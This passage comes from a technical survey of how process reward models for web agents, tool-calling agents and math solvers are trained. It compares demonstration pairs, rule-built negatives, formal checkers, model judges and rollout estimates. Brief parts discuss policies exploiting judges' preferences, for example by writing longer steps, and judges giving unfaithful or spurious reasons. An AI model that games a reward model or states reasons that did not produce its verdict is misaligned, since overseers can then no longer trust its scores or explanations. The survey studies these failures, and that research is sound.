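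f(a) − f(b) = log [e(a)/q(a)] − log [e(b)/q(b)].

The score measures how much more often experts take an action than the models propose it. It doesn't include the action's chance of success. If 70 percent of experts use the filter and 30 percent scroll, while the models propose the filter 30 percent of the time and scrolling 20 percent, the filter scores 0.85 and scrolling 0.41. But if the models propose the filter 40 percent of the time and scrolling 10 percent, the scores become 0.56 and 1.10. Scrolling now scores higher because the models seldom propose it, even though less than half as many experts scroll as use the filter. The WebPRM Collection also favors scrolling. Kim and colleagues report that scrolling makes up a smaller share of the rejected actions than of the chosen ones, and clicking a larger share.

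Demonstrations leave two other gaps. Each pair compares an expert's action with an alternative, so no pair compares two rejected actions. If the expert scrolled, the data don't show that the filter is better than "Book now", and an agent choosing between those two needs that comparison. Successful demonstrations also include few pages that people reach only by mistake. A PRM may therefore have seen few examples of an agent that is on the wrong hotel's page and should go back, although agents spend a lot of time on such pages.

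Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't guarantee that every rejected action is wrong, and they don't estimate the error rate. The best available estimate is for a closely related dataset, the training pairs of WebArbiter, a comparative PRM. These pairs start from the same pool of demonstrations and also use sampled actions. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* reports a manual check of 100 of these pairs, 30 of which were false negatives.

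### Building the rejected action by rule

The same team also found that many of WebArbiter's pairs are too easy. In only 24.19 percent of them, both actions have the same type, such as two clicks, and target elements that are on the page. Most of the others have an obvious giveaway, such as a rejected action that refers to an element that doesn't exist or types text where the expert clicked. A PRM can get such a pair right by checking whether the element is there, without considering the user's request.

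SurfPRM (September 2026) constructs the rejected action from the demonstrations instead of sampling it from a model. It uses 854 successful attempts on 50 websites to build a graph for each website, with the page elements as nodes. The graph links an element to the interactive element that contains it, such as an option to its drop-down menu, and also links two elements that an expert used one after the other. Because the browser gives elements new identifiers whenever a page reloads, the method matches elements by their role, name and position on the page.

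Six rules then propose an element on the current page that the expert didn't use at that step. The examples come from the paper.

| Rule | Example of a rejected action | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar label, far away in the graph | Opening the 1984 film *Dune* when the task is about the 2021 one | 5,022 |
| Move away from the goal | Clicking on a promotion instead of submitting the search | 4,020 |
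| Action too early | Submitting a search before typing the keywords | 304 |
| Nearby element | Picking 25 February instead of 28 January in a booking calendar | 223 |
| Repeated action | Hovering over the same artist's profile again | 166 |
| Loop | Clicking on the home page logo while search suggestions are open | 86 |

With these rules, the share of pairs with two real elements and the same action type rose to 74.60 percent. No rejected action in the final set refers to a missing element. A manual audit of 100 pairs found 12 false negatives, compared with 30 in WebArbiter's data. With a sample of this size, the true rate for SurfPRM could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 20 percent, but the difference from WebArbiter is too large to attribute to chance.

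The rules can still mislabel good actions. If the expert sets the cancellation filter and then the price filter, the rule about acting too early can label the price filter as a rejected action for the earlier step. That rule supplies few pairs, however. The two largest rules account for 92 percent of the dataset, and the graph constrains them less than the description suggests. It has 116,182 element nodes but only 8,271 links, so at least 85 percent of the elements have no links. An element without links automatically counts as far from the expert's target, and also as further from the goal because the method treats a missing path as an infinite distance. Both rules can thus pick almost any element that the demonstrations never touched, although the first also requires a similar label. The method chooses its alternatives better, but it still relies on the assumption that what experts didn't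 do is worse.

SurfPRM also introduces its own giveaway, because the type of action can reveal which one was chosen. The rules never propose scrolling, going back or sending the final answer to the user as rejected actions. These actions, which don't involve a page element, are the chosen ones in 16.6 percent of the pairs, always against an action on a page element. The data contain no example of an agent that scrolls past the filter it needs or reports success before it has booked anything. A PRM could therefore learn to prefer scrolling or answering to clicking.

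In the last check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged each of 10,000 pairs up to five times, and a pair was removed only if all five verdicts contradicted the label. This removed 179 pairs, or 1.8 percent, far fewer than the 12 percent that people found to be false negatives among the surviving pairs. The test is lenient by design. If each verdict were a coin toss, a pair would still pass 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The first verdict that agrees with the label also supplies the written explanation that the PRM learns to imitate, so for a false negative the PRM learns to imitate an argument for the wrong conclusion.

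To find out which parts of the method matter, the SurfPRM team trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different data and compared them on three sets of web tasks. Raising the share of pairs with real elements and matching types from 24 to 40, 60 and 75 percent increased average accuracy on pairs from 74.2 to 75.5, 77.9 and 80.7 percent. Pairs from the rules about repetition and timing helped little on their own, though there were only 470 of them. Training on them alone gave an average accuracy on pairs of 72.8 percent, against 72.5 percent for the untrained model.

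The most informative experiment replaced the graph with rules that use only the current page. The number of pairs, the share with matching types and the checks by GPT-5.6 Sol stayed nearly the same. The table shows BoN accuracy, the share of test states in which the model ranks the right action above every rejected alternative.

| Test tasks | WebArbiter's pairs | Rules without the graph | SurfPRM |
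|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 55.2 | 59.7 | 55.2 |
| AssistantBench | 40.0 | 30.0 | 56.7 |
| WorkArena | 35.4 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| Average | 43.5 | 42.0 | 51.3 |

The paper concludes from the averages that the graph is critical, but most of the average gain comes from AssistantBench, and the version without the graph did better on WebArena. The AssistantBench percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which implies 30 test states, against 201 for WebArena and 212 for WorkArena. If every state counts equally, SurfPRM gets 217 of 443 right and the version without the graph gets 206. That reduces the lead from 9.3 points to 2.5, which could easily be noise.

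The evidence for the data as a whole is stronger. SurfPRM's pairs gave higher averages than WebArbiter's for all six base models in the study. With the largest, a 9-billion-parameter model, average BoN accuracy over three evaluation runs was 68.0 percent with SurfPRM's pairs and 64.1 percent with WebArbiter's. Most of the improvement probably comes from harder pairs with fewer false negatives, but it is unclear how much of it requires a graph.

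### Steps that a program can check

In mathematics and logic, a program can sometimes prove that a step is wrong. FoVer, a method by Kamoi and colleagues, has language models write solutions in a formal language and then runs a checker on each step. For logic problems, the checker is Z3, which searches for a way to make the step's premises true and its conclusion false. If no such way exists, the step is correct. For proofs about mathematical word problems, the checker is the proof assistant Isabelle.

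In one example, the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A solution first derives B from A and "if A then B", which Z3 confirms. It then derives C from B and "if A then B". C follows from the premises, but not from the ones this step cites, so Z3 marks the step as wrong. Rollouts would probably not reveal the error, because the solution still reaches the right answer.

*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) had earlier labeled steps using the position of the first error found by the compiler of Lean, another proof language. FoVer's dataset is broader, with 40,000 steps from logic and theorem proving, half of them wrong. Two models trained on it became much better at finding errors in ordinary mathematical solutions. Their ProcessBench scores, which give the percent probability that a model rates a random correct step above a random wrong one, rose from 67.4 to 77.3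 and from 75.9 to 85.8. The gains were smaller when the models chose the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 54.7 percent with one model and from 64.8 to 66.2 percent with the other.

Formal labels also lead to a typical error, but it appears when the PRM is used, not in the dataset. A PRM trained on exact proofs can be too strict with informal reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues show a solution that rounds 5.444… to 5.44 on the way to a whole-number answer. The untrained model scored this harmless step 1.00, while the FoVer model scored it 0.68.

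A checker can also guarantee that a constructed mistake really is a mistake, which SurfPRM's rules cannot. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a correct chain of logical steps and alter one of them, for example by applying a rule in the wrong direction. For most types of error, they then use a prover to test whether the altered conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and discard the example if it does. They also recompute every later step from the false conclusion, so that the rest of the chain is consistent with it and the altered step is the only error.

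When a PRM trained on this data chose among eight solutions to each logic problem, average accuracy rose from 52.8 to 59.1 percent with one base model and from 56.7 to 61.5 percent with another. An existing mathematics PRM already reached 61.0 percent with the second model, so the benefit over ordinary training data was slight there. The errors in the data also come from a fixed set of templates and may not resemble the mistakes that language models make.

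These methods differ less in the resources they need than they did in 2023. FoVer needs one model call per solution to produce labels, while the rollout-based datasets that Kamoi and colleagues compare it with need eight calls per step, or 80 for a ten-step solution. SurfPRM's model calls cost about 335 dollars for 10,000 pairs, but the figure is that low only because people had already recorded the demonstrations. Accuracy is harder to compare because each audit checks something different. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for models that write software tests, people reviewed 450 step labels from rollouts and corrected 46, or 10 percent. That is close to SurfPRM's 12 percent, but SurfPRM's figure comes from looking for valid alternatives to an expert's click, rather than from judging reasoning steps.

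The methods differ more in which tasks they cover. A person can demonstrate almost anything on a website, whereas a formal checker needs a task with exact rules, which some agent tasks have. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores an agent's individual actions using programs that can solve the task from any intermediate state. In a small Sokoban puzzle, for example, an exhaustive search could determine whether a push leaves the puzzle solvable. This gives a correct label without demonstrations or rollouts, but a task that a program can already solve is mainly useful as a test case or as practice for harder ones.

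For other tasks, a program can still check the form of an action. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation in a model's program against the input and output types that the operation declares. The paper presents such checks as an alternative to PRMs, which are learned judges and therefore open to gaming. On the hotel page, such a check would catch a click on a button that doesn't exist or a name in the date field. It would accept the filter, the scroll and "Book now", because all three are well-formed and only the user's request makes one of them wrong.

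## Language models as labellers and as judges

A program can check whether an action is well-formed, but usually not whether it suits the user's request. A language model can attempt both checks and costs much less than a person. Researchers use language models to label the pairs used to train and test PRMs. They also train language models to be *generative PRMs*, which write a judgement in words before giving a score or verdict.

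### Pairs labelled by a model

Agents that work with software tools choose among function calls rather than clicks. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *ToolPRMBench*, a dataset of just under 1,000 pairs of such calls. They started from four existing benchmarks, which supply a correct trajectory or a list of milestones for each task, and found the rejected calls in two ways.

In *offline sampling*, a model receives the correct history up to some step and proposes the next call. If the tool and its main arguments match the reference, the researchers discard the step. Otherwise, the reference call becomes the chosen action and the model's call the rejected one. The environment never runs the model's call, so the next step also starts from the correct history. This isolates single mistakes, but it again relies on the assumption that any call that differs from the reference is worse.

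In *online sampling*, the model attempts the whole task, and the researchers keep only the failures. An annotator model reads each failed attempt alongside the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. The correction becomes the chosen action, and the original step becomes the rejected one. For example, a user wants some files copied into another folder, and the agent gives the copy tool file paths, which it doesn't accept. The chosen action instead changes to the right directory first.

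Online pairs depend on the annotator correctly identifying the agent's first mistake. If an agent on the hotel page scrolls, opens a non-refundable offer and books it, the annotator has to recognise that only the booking was a mistake. The pairs also don't show how to recover from a mistake, because each history stops before the first one. Since the annotator writes every chosen action and the agent supplies every rejected one, a PRM could learn to recognise the annotator's style.

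To remove bad labels, Li and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku to judge whether the chosen action in each pair was strictly better than the other. They kept a pair if all three models judged the chosen action better and dropped it if none did, and people checked some of the split cases. The labels matched human judgement in 96 of 100 sampled verified pairs, so the true rate is plausibly between 90 and 98 percent.

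GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku had both voted on these labels, but when they took the finished test, they picked the labelled action in only 44 and 46 percent of the pairs from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. That is no better than chance, and it is hard to reconcile with the human check. The vote may have been too easy to pass, because the models were asked whether the chosen action was better, which revealed the expected answer. But about a third of the pairs come from BFCL, so if many of those labels were wrong, the human check should have found more than four errors, unless the people checking also knew the expected answer.

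A PRM with only 4 billion parameters reached 86 percent after training on other BFCL pairs, so the BFCL labels follow some pattern. That pattern could reflect real features of the tasks, such as the copy tool's unusual rules, or the way the annotator writes corrections.

It takes less work to skip the failed attempts and have a model insert a mistake of a given type into a correct trajectory. Li and colleagues tried this for two of the benchmarks. On the first, accuracy rose by more than 22 percent in relative terms for both PRMs they trained. On the second, one PRM became slightly worse and the other hardly improved.

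### A model that labels its own steps

The labeller can also be the policy itself. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models with 7 and 72 billion parameters to judge their own solutions step by step. At each step, the model writes six candidates, compares them in pairs, and scores each by the number of comparisons it wins. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the highest-scoring one. If all six tie, the search drops the previous step and goes back. The model then trains on the collected pairs with DPO, and the whole process runs for three rounds.

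The models first need outside training data. The researchers trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to pick the best and worst steps in a tree search. OpenAI's o1 then compared each pair in both orders and explained its choice. The researchers kept only the pairs for which o1 agreed with the PRM in both orders. They then trained the models on about 4,200 of these judgements and 28,889 worked solutions, to teach them to compare steps and to solve problems in the required format.

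Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because, in a test, GPT-4o agreed with people 88 percent of the time when comparing two steps but only 32 percent of the time when scoring whole solutions. The test replaces scores with comparisons and whole solutions with steps at the same time, so either change could have raised agreement. Agreement by chance is also much more likely with two options than on a scale with several points.

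After three rounds, the larger model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9 to 60.6 percent. A version that scored whole solutions instead of steps fell from 57.1 to 55.8 percent. But about four fifths of the larger model's gain came from two small competition sets, on which it solved eight more problems in total. It gained only about one percentage point each on GSM8K and MATH.

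The model's accuracy in comparing steps was 95.6 percent both before and after the three rounds, so it didn't become a better judge. This figure mostly measures agreement with the original PRM and o1, because they supplied the test labels.

On MATH, the model's average step became 58 percent longer, while the number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5, so whole solutions grew by only about 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer steps partly to the judge's preferences. A longer step gets further towards the answer, so it tends to look better to the judge than a short one, and the model may have learned to put more into each step. An agent can similarly lengthen the reasoning it writes before a click, though not the click itself.

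### When the labeller and the PRM are related

A majority vote among models corrects mistakes only if the models make different ones. Suppose three models each misjudge 10 percent of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8 percent of pairs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three misjudge the same pairs, the majority is still wrong on 10 percent. For models trained on similar text, or on one another's output, the majority's error rate is likely to be somewhere in between.

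Language models used as judges can also favour text from their own model family. *Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) lists this tendency, called self-enhancement bias, among the known faults of model judges in its review of earlier research. A PRM that learns from such a judge may learn the same bias. If another model from that family then tests the PRM, agreement caused by the shared bias will look like accuracy.

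Web-Shepherd has several of these connections. Kim and colleagues built it on Qwen models, and other Qwen models proposed many of the rejected actions in its training data. GPT-4o wrote the training checklists and later graded checklists from several models. It gave the highest grade, 4.21 out of 5, to a model trained on its own checklists, and gave itself 4.16. The result may be genuine, since GPT-4o also had reference checklists to compare against, but confirming it would require an unrelated judge.

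The reasons attached to the actions are a more serious concern. The human annotators recorded what they did but not why, so a large Qwen model wrote a reason for each chosen action afterwards, given the page before the action and a screenshot of the result. The rejected actions presumably came with reasons that models wrote before acting. Web-Shepherd takes these reasons as input along with the actions, so it could learn to prefer reasons written with hindsight. That cue is absent when the agent is running, because every candidate's reason is written before its result is known. The experiments don't measure how much Web-Shepherd depends on this cue.

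### Scoring against a checklist

Web-Shepherd judges an action in three stages. It first turns the instruction into a short checklist of subgoals. For each candidate action, it then writes a paragraph of feedback and labels every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item counts as "Yes" if the current action completes it or an earlier one already has. Finally, it computes a score from the probabilities it gives to the labels:

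r(s, a) = (1/L) Σ [P_l(Yes) + 0.5 P_l(In Progress)],

where L is the number of items and l runs over them. Here are invented probabilities for the hotel task, with the two probability columns for the filter.

| Checklist item | P(Yes) | P(In Progress) | Item score, filter | Item score, scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the city and dates | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Limit the results to refundable rooms under 150 dollars | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
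| Choose a suitable room | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Complete the booking | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.41** | **0.32** |

The filter scores highest because it completes most of the second item. Unlike scores from training on pairs alone, these scores can be compared across pages in one task, because each measures how much of the same list is complete. But they aren't probabilities of success, and a checklist like this one gives a disastrous action much the same score as a useless one. Booking the non-refundable room makes success impossible, but it still scores at least 0.24 because it can't undo the first item.

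Using probabilities helps separate candidates that would often tie under plain labels, since three labels applied to a list of four items allow only nine possible scores. Kim and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which Web-Shepherd ranked the right action first at every step. With a single judgement, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 12.2 percent using plain labels and 43.1 percent using probabilities. Averaging the probabilities from five sampled judgements raised the share to 51.4 percent. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding the "In Progress" label to "Yes" and "No" raised it from 5.2 to 11.3 percent.

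They also trained a version with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data. It did worse, especially on websites unlike those in the training data, and seemed to make little use of the checklist. Removing either the checklist or the written feedback from the generative version also reduced accuracy substantially.

The quality of the checklist limits the quality of Web-Shepherd's scores. With reference checklists, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked every step of a task correctly in about 64 percent of tasks, averaged over four test sets. With its own checklists, the figure was about 53 percent. Some of its checklists included pages or functions that the website didn't have. If the hotel site had no cancellation filter, for instance, a checklist item that required one would reward the agent for looking for it. Web-Shepherd also misjudged the effects of actions, sometimes giving a low score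 to a scroll that would have revealed the right button.

Even a reasonable checklist can impose one route through a website. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GitLab, a site for managing code. The task is to create a milestone, and the checklist places this function under "Project information", although it is under "Issues". Web-Shepherd labels the four checklist items "Yes", "In Progress", "No" and "No" for a click on "Project information", and "Yes", "No", "No" and "No" for a click on "Issues". If the labels were certain, the scores would be 0.375 and 0.25, so the wrong click would rank higher.

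### Comparing actions by principles

WebArbiter compares two candidate actions without using a checklist. It reads the actions and the agent's reasons for them, then writes a summary of the page, a set of weighted criteria, a comparison and a verdict. In the GitLab example, it gave a 45 percent weight to whether the click moved towards creating a milestone, and chose "Issues".

WebArbiter's training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI's o3 writes justifications for 10,000 pairs of actions from the WebPRM Collection, and WebArbiter learns to reproduce them word by word. This is *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one. In each justification, o3 derives principles from the task and the page, then applies them to both actions.

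The second stage is reinforcement learning on the roughly 20,000 remaining pairs. WebArbiter writes seven judgements of each pair and gets a reward of +1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. Training then makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely. If five of the seven match, the average reward is 0.43, so the matching judgements are 0.57 above it and the others 1.43 below. If all seven match or all seven fail, every reward equals the average, so the pair provides no training signal. A penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version.

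Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model to find out what each part contributes. The table shows BoN accuracy in percent. The reported average gives equal weight to four sets of tasks, including Mind2Web, which resembles the training data. The last column averages the other three sets, weighted by their number of test states.

| Version | Reported average | Mind2Web | Other three sets |
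|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.78 | 39.18 | 40.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 48.33 | 86.00 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with principles in the prompt | 58.75 | 88.00 | 49.1 |
| Distilled reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 55.16 | 94.34 | 42.9 |
| Full WebArbiter | 74.60 | 89.53 | 69.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on familiar tasks but slightly reduced it on others. It evidently taught the model something specific to the training data, perhaps one of the features that give away the rejected actions. The version with distilled reasoning and without principles did best on Mind2Web but far worse than the full model on the other sets, so principles seem to matter mainly for unfamiliar tasks. The small differences are not very reliable, because the smallest set has only 30 states and some of its scores, such as 33.6 percent,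 aren't possible in a single run.

Training on reasoning improved accuracy even without reinforcement learning. On the same 10,000 pairs, the model reached an average BoN accuracy of 60.25 percent when trained on distilled justifications and 53.96 percent when trained on verdicts alone. Most of this difference comes from one set of tasks, WorkArena. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised the average from 60.25 to 74.60 percent, although it also used twice as many new pairs.

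Zhang and colleagues write that the first stage passes on o3's biases and that reinforcement learning corrects them by aligning verdicts with correctness, which here means agreement with the labels. But about 30 percent of WebArbiter's training pairs were false negatives in the manual audit described earlier. On these pairs, a judge gets no credit for recognising that both actions are valid, only for guessing which one the expert took.

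### Three ways to train a judge of tool calls

The three PRMs that Li and colleagues trained on their own tool-use pairs allow a similar comparison. All start from Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The first learns to give only a verdict. The second learns to write two to six sentences of reasoning first, in imitation of GPT-5-mini. The third, after an initial round of supervised training, gets a reward of 1 if the right answer appears after its reasoning and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, even a reply that named both actions would earn the reward.

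The training set has only 542 pairs, from BFCL and ToolSandbox. The table gives accuracy in percent on new pairs from these benchmarks and on pairs from two others, GTA and ToolTalk. Each figure is the average of two benchmarks.

| Model | BFCL and ToolSandbox (in distribution) | GTA and ToolTalk (out of distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Verdict only | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Reasoning first | 70.4 | 56.0 |
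| Reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 79.0 |

Both supervised versions improved on familiar benchmarks but did 20.4 and 13.6 percent worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning improved results on both kinds of benchmark, with a relative gain of 21.8 percent on the unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues conclude that supervised training overfits and that reinforcement learning produces more robust judges.

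How the pairs were made may explain part of this. Online sampling supplied pairs for the two training benchmarks, while the other two probably relied on offline sampling. A PRM that learned to recognise the annotator's corrections would do well on the first group and gain nothing on the second. The verdict-only model fell from 63.5 to 38.1 percent on GTA, clearly below chance, so it had learned something that led it to wrong choices there. Reinforcement learning wasn't better on every benchmark. On ToolSandbox it reached 70.0 percent, against 83.0 percent for the version that imitates reasoning.

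The WebArbiter results don't contradict this, although reinforcement learning alone did badly on unfamiliar websites. In both projects, the best judge overall had supervised training first and reinforcement learning afterwards. This order is promising, but the evidence doesn't establish a general rule, because each comparison used one small model family and one of them used only a few hundred pairs.

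### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A generative PRM writes its reasons before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on them. But its input also includes the page and both actions, which might settle the verdict before it writes any reasons. It might then produce reasons to match. Those reasons could sound sensible, but a developer couldn't learn from them why the PRM chose an action or when it is likely to fail.

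Better accuracy with reasoning doesn't show that a model uses the reasons it states. Writing a few hundred words gives the model more computation before it has to answer, which might help whatever the words say. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the version of WebArbiter without principles makes its choices first and then writes reasons to justify them. Their evidence is that version's lower accuracy on unfamiliar websites, which could have other causes.

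In one of WebArbiter's failure cases, the agent has to set a GitLab status, and a candidate action describes the right menu option but refers to the wrong element on the page. WebArbiter lists "correct element reference" among its criteria but approves the reference without checking it, and picks the action. In another case, it chooses to hover over a to-do link instead of clicking it because hovering is "safe". Here the stated reason may have caused the mistake, since giving safety a large weight favours an action that does nothing.

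WebArbiter also names a winner without computing a weighted total. In two of the four analyses printed in the paper, the weights add up to 90 and 110 percent instead of 100.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a study of chatbot reward models, reports that correct answers with faulty reasoning are very rare in mathematics but common when a model judges which of two responses is better. Chance explains much of the difference, because a judge with two options is right half the time by guessing. Suppose a judge reasons correctly about half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 75 percent of all pairs, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

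*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Gemini-3-Pro compared each judge's reasons with reference reasons. A correct verdict counted as spurious if the judge missed the decisive points, for example by praising bullet points in a reply whose merit was empathy. On a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, 40.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were spurious. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict raised the model's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 percent but also raised the spurious share to 46.9 percent. In a smaller model, the same training hardly changed the spurious share.

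WebArbiter gets this kind of reward in its second stage, so its reasons could get worse while its verdicts improve. However, the measure is itself biased, because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged the comparisons while also being one of the models evaluated. It ranked best, with only 5.6 percent spurious verdicts.

A judge that gives poor reasons for its verdicts may harm the model trained with it. Lai and colleagues used two judges with nearly equal accuracy to train copies of the same chatbot. One judge had a spurious-verdict rate of 40.0 percent and the other 59.0 percent. Reward rose steadily for both copies, but performance improved with the first judge and collapsed with the second. The judges also differed in other ways, so this single comparison can't show that their reasons caused the different outcomes, but accuracy alone didn't predict them.

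Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a similar gap when they compared models' reasons with reasons written by people. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better reply about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones almost 50 percent less. When a user asked for an advertisement of at most 100 characters, for example, o3 checked the lengths of the replies, while o3-mini praised one reply for its emoji and its claim to be short enough. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but AI safety researchers usually reserve that term for a model that behaves well in training to protect other goals, and their results don't require such a motive.

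These studies measure how good a judge's reasons are, not whether those reasons produce its verdict. Testing for causation requires changing something and observing the effect. Tapwal and colleagues kept pairs of summaries fixed and changed irrelevant labels, such as which summary supposedly came from a language model. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels, so the explanations were justifying preferences they had not produced. The effect was much smaller when the judge first wrote notes with quotations and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. The notes then determine the score, although they can still be biased.

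*JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict criminal judgments, changes the relevant facts instead. The prediction moved in the legally expected direction 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent after ordinary supervised training and 43 percent before any training. This shows that the prediction responds to the facts. *JPO* presents it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but a model could respond to the facts without using its written reasoning.

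The paper also found that, in distillation, a teacher model given the correct judgment tended to start from it and reason backwards. Instructing the teacher to reason forwards from the case improved both the student's predictions and its response to changed facts. According to Zhang and colleagues, o3 also received the correct label with each pair when it wrote WebArbiter's training examples. GPT-5-mini wrote the reasoning for the tool-use PRM without being given the correct labels.

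One could directly test whether an agent PRM's verdict depends on its written comparison by replacing the comparison with one that favours the other action and checking whether the verdict changes to match. None of the experiments on Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter or the tool-use PRMs does this. Until one does, the models' explanations are best treated as clues to their verdicts, since they may not show how the models reached them.

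Developers can also train models to give better reasons. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons match human ones, so a right answer with irrelevant reasons gets no reward. The average match rose to 37 percent, from 25 percent with rewards for the verdict alone. Someone still has to supply good reasons or judge them, and a language model may not do this reliably. *C2-Faith* (2026) finds that the ranking of model judges at spotting unfaithful reasoning depends on the task, and warns that the cases they miss can enter PRM training unnoticed. With agents, a program can check some of a PRM's claims because they are about the page itself. In the GitLab example, it could look up the element and find that it wasn't the status option.

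## Preferences computed from rollouts and final outcomes

If a program can check whether a finished attempt succeeded, a developer can run the agent many times and use the results to work out the value of each step. These values can serve as step labels, so nobody has to judge each step directly.

### Counting successful rollouts

*Monte Carlo estimation* runs K rollouts from a step and estimates Q as the share that succeed. If the true value is q, the standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/K), which is 0.18 for q = 0.5 and K = 8. With those values, the estimate is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 in 29 percent of cases.

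Suppose two actions on the same page have true values of 0.5 and 0.6. With eight rollouts each, the better action gets the higher estimate 56 percent of the time, the worse action gets it 25 percent of the time, and the estimates tie 18 percent of the time. Getting the order wrong less than 5 percent of the time would take more than 100 rollouts per action.

The method became popular through research on mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sampled about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems. From each step, a 7-billion-parameter "completer" model finished the solution eight times, and a program compared the answers with the known one. The step's *soft* label is the share of those answers that are correct, and its *hard* label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience.

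Hard labels discard most of the information about value. With eight rollouts, the filter on the hotel page (true value 0.8) would almost always get a label of 1, but scrolling (0.3) would get a 1 in 94 percent of cases. More rollouts make this worse. A step with a 10 percent chance of success gets a 1 in 34 percent of cases with four rollouts and in 57 percent with eight.

Wang and colleagues observed the same effect on 160 steps they labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts, 86 percent of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell as they added rollouts. The labels in the training set are probably less accurate, because they came from a much smaller completer and eight rollouts, and many are for harder problems.

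The PRM was still useful. When choosing among 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked a correct one 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for an ORM and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. When another model wrote the solutions, the PRM's lead over both was less than 2 points. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to the PRM800K solutions coming from a different kind of model.

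*SCAN* (2025) names noise and heavy computation as the two main problems with Monte Carlo labels. One way to reduce the computation is to look only for the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how the OmegaPRM method does this by binary search. If rollouts from the middle of a failed solution can still succeed, the first error comes later; otherwise, it comes earlier. A 16-step solution then needs rollouts from four steps instead of 16. But the search assumes that a solution never recovers from its first error, and web agents often do recover.

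### Pairs from a search tree

Estimates that are too noisy to serve as scores may still rank two actions correctly if the actions' true values are far apart. With eight rollouts per action, scrolling gets a higher estimate than the filter in only 0.7 percent of cases, and the two tie in 2 percent. This is the main argument for turning rollouts into preference pairs. A developer can pair the actions with the highest and lowest estimates and ignore the rest.

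Pairing the actions with the highest and lowest estimates is also risky, because noise alone can create a gap between them. If five actions all have a true value of 0.5, the highest and lowest of their eight-rollout estimates will differ by about 0.4 on average. The PRM learns nothing useful from that pair, despite the clear gap, because the two actions are equally good.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2025) takes its preference pairs from Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass through the tree follows one solution to its end, then adds 1 to the total of every step on the path if the answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's Q estimate is its total divided by its number of visits. Because one pass updates every step on its path, this takes less compute than running separate rollouts for each step. However, the search visits promising steps more often, so the estimates for poor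 steps are usually the noisiest.

At each point in a solution, Guan and colleagues labeled the two candidate steps with the highest estimates as chosen and the two with the lowest as rejected. The chosen steps also had to lead to a right answer and the rejected ones to a wrong answer. They trained a *process preference model* on the four resulting pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its scores lie between −1 and 1, so two steps' scores differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability that one step is preferred to another is at most σ(2), or about 0.88.

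The policy and the preference model improved together over four rounds, and each round used the latest models to search for better solutions. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 58.8 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems. After four rounds, the policy alone solved 78.4 percent, and it solved 89.4 percent when the preference model guided a search over eight solutions.

To test whether pairs help, Guan and colleagues also trained a PRM to predict the Q estimates directly, using squared error. The preference model scored higher on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest gap is one problem out of 30. On MATH, the preference model scored 89.4 percent and the other PRM 88.2 percent. The consistency suggests that pairs have a real but small advantage. An ORM reached only 82.6 percent on MATH, but it chose among finished solutions while the other two models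 guided a tree search, so the difference isn't due to the reward models alone.

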